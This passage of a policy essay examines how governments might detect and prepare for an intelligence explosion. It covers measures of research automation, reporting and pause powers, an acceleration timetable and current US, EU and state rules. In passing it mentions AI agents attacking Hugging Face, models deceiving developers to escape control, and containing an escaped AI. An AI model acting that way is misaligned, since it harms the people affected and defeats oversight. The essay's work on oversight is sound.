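| Claude writes the code | Over 80% | Yes |
| Claude does at least large portions of the task under close direction | Over 90% | Yes |
| Claude does most of the task under high-level supervision | 26% | No |
| Claude finds and solves the problem with nobody involved | None | No |

The third definition seems closest to the idea, since a researcher who only supervises has handed over most of the work. But it doesn't specify whose research to count. Suppose Anthropic does a fifth of the world's frontier AI research and everyone else has automated 10 per cent of theirs. The worldwide share is then 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 10, or about 13 per cent. An intelligence explosion needs only one company, and that company could be well past the trigger while the worldwide average was still below it.

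There may be little time to settle this. Chan and colleagues cite a rise in Anthropic's share from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate it would pass half in January 2027. Two readings of a prototype index are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over. But if a government spent a year negotiating a definition, the event might happen before it finished.

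A usable trigger would be narrower and would make clear who measures, what counts and who has to act. For example, the national security adviser might have to convene the relevant departments within three days if an independent auditor finds that AI has led more than half of one developer's research for two months running.

That trigger requires only a meeting, which may be the right level of commitment. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They point out that policy hardly changed when AI passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that researchers designed to last for years. They conclude that officials should use indicators to keep reassessing the situation, without committing to particular actions. But policy may have stayed the same because nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed those tests, which would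 be a reason to make commitments in advance. A compulsory meeting addresses both concerns, because officials can't ignore the measurement but remain free to decide that it was a false alarm.

Support for explicit triggers is stronger in the report's summary than in that chapter. Language models did most of the drafting, which may help explain the mismatch, although human committees also produce such mismatches.

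### What Hinton, Bengio and others ask for

Chan and colleagues made the most prominent request for government preparation in their September 2026 paper. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI. According to InfoCom, Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their companies.

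Their first priority is information. They ask governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Economists need the spending breakdown to judge whether the feedback loop would accelerate or fade. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, and any internal incidents. Some companies might have supervisors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at nuclear power stations.

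The second priority is the ability to slow AI development. Governments could set safety conditions for further development, or limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period. They could require AI research to take place on isolated networks. They could also work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs, a milder measure than cutting the power to a whole building. Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except its favourite.

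They also want governments to prepare for international conflict. Countries would decide in advance whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research, make sure the rival understood that policy, and develop ways to verify its compliance with any agreement. They recommend war games about an intelligence explosion, citing Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's game and RAND's Cyber Surprise. Of these, only the AI Futures Project's game simulates a comparable acceleration.

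The third priority, helping society to cope, includes emergency plans for major cyber and biological incidents, mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control. Chan and colleagues also want courts, legislatures and citizens to have AI tools for detecting and contesting unlawful uses of AI by those in power. The paper is an agenda for governments and does not contain the emergency plans themselves, so governments still have to decide which department writes each one.

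The paper estimates a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else gets in the way, which gives those plans a timetable. In that estimate, the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

| Months after full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start | Months until the pace has risen more than tenfold |
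|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 10.5 | 2.3 times | 7 |
| 15 | 5 times | 2 |
| 17 | 11 times | 0 |

Most of the warning comes while the acceleration still looks moderate. If a regulator adopted a speed test like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and waited for three months of progress at five times the starting pace, progress would exceed ten times the starting pace before the test was complete. The real timing could be very different, because estimates of research returns range from low enough for progress to fade to high enough for it to accelerate even faster. But a plan that starts with a year of consultation will fail in any of the faster cases.

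A footnote says that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leaves it for future work. Governments would therefore have to watch for the start of something that its leading theorists can't yet define precisely. They could track several imperfect measures at once and send someone to inspect the company if the measures disagree.

### Present harms and unlikely explosions

Officials have limited time and money, so work on runaway AI leaves less for dealing with fraud, faulty decisions about benefits, and the cyberattacks that are already happening. Sarma and colleagues take this objection seriously. They add that badly designed safety rules could favour large companies, weaken defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

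They reply that governments can begin with measures that are useful in any scenario. A government that hires people who can test AI systems will also need them to test ordinary products. If transformative AI doesn't come until 2050, the government will just have built up this expertise early. A lead agency, working telephone numbers and offline backups would also help against an ordinary criminal attack.

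The reply works for most of what ranked highest in the pilot study, but not for everything a government would need in an intelligence explosion. Mengesha and colleagues found four capabilities that only their most extreme scenarios called for: containing computing power, models, AI systems in use, and infrastructure. These capabilities are the most relevant to stopping an AI that had escaped, and the objection applies fully to them. A government could reasonably write the law and procedures for them and test them on a small scale, while waiting to buy expensive equipment until a trigger gave it more reason to do so.

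### What official bodies have to do

By early December 2026 several official bodies and laws dealt with some part of an AI emergency. They mostly require reports.

| Body or law | Exercise | Plan | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | No | A strategy for adopting and governing advanced AI | Yes, to Congress |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | None announced | None announced | Yes, to the president |
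| US–China incident channel | None announced | None announced | Allows the two countries to exchange warnings |
| EU AI Act | No | Developers' own safety frameworks, under a code of practice | Yes, serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers' own safety frameworks | Yes, serious incidents and internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Developers' own safety frameworks | Yes, serious incidents |

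Congress created the steering committee in the defence authorisation act for 2026 to look ahead to AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. The committee is due to report by 31 January 2027. This mandate suits scenario planning, but a strategy for the armed forces need not cover how a civilian official would stop a training run. The public may also learn little about the strategy. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes experts urging the Pentagon to share more information about its main AI office, which it has renamed the Super Intelligence Office.

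Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. The force has 120 days to write a report, which makes it due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. In the table above, progress goes from five times to more than ten times its starting pace in about half that time.

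The force's subjects are well chosen. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the force will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. These questions arise directly from the events of June and July.

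It is less clear what the force can do with the answers. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that Trump's announcement did not specify the force's authority, and that nothing published gives it a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed days earlier. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

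Clayton has cited the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which developed risk models with the financial industry, as examples to follow. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, in which large banks have to show that they could survive a hypothetical recession designed by the Fed. If Clayton extended the example to stress tests, AI companies would have to show a regulator how they would respond to a scenario they hadn't written, which nothing in the table requires.

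The channel with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Washington announced it on 25 September, along with regular talks that Axios described as a "super intelligence" dialogue. It could become the back channel that players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. As a simple test, one government could report an invented incident outside working hours and time how long the other takes to reach someone who understands it.

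The EU, Californian and New York rules impose duties on companies. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York will require reports within 72 hours. The EU requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, and has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Mengesha and colleagues say the second duty applies from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

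These laws are weakest on what happens inside companies. California requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, but not to report how much of their research AI now does. Its definition of a critical incident covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so that clause doesn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. A similar attack might count under another clause, on models that deceive their developers to escape control, but settling whether it does could take longer than the 15 days developers have to report an incident.

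Mengesha and colleagues point out that a reporting duty depends on the assumption that whoever receives the report can act on it. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office knows how to run an exercise, but SB 53 doesn't require it to run one about AI.
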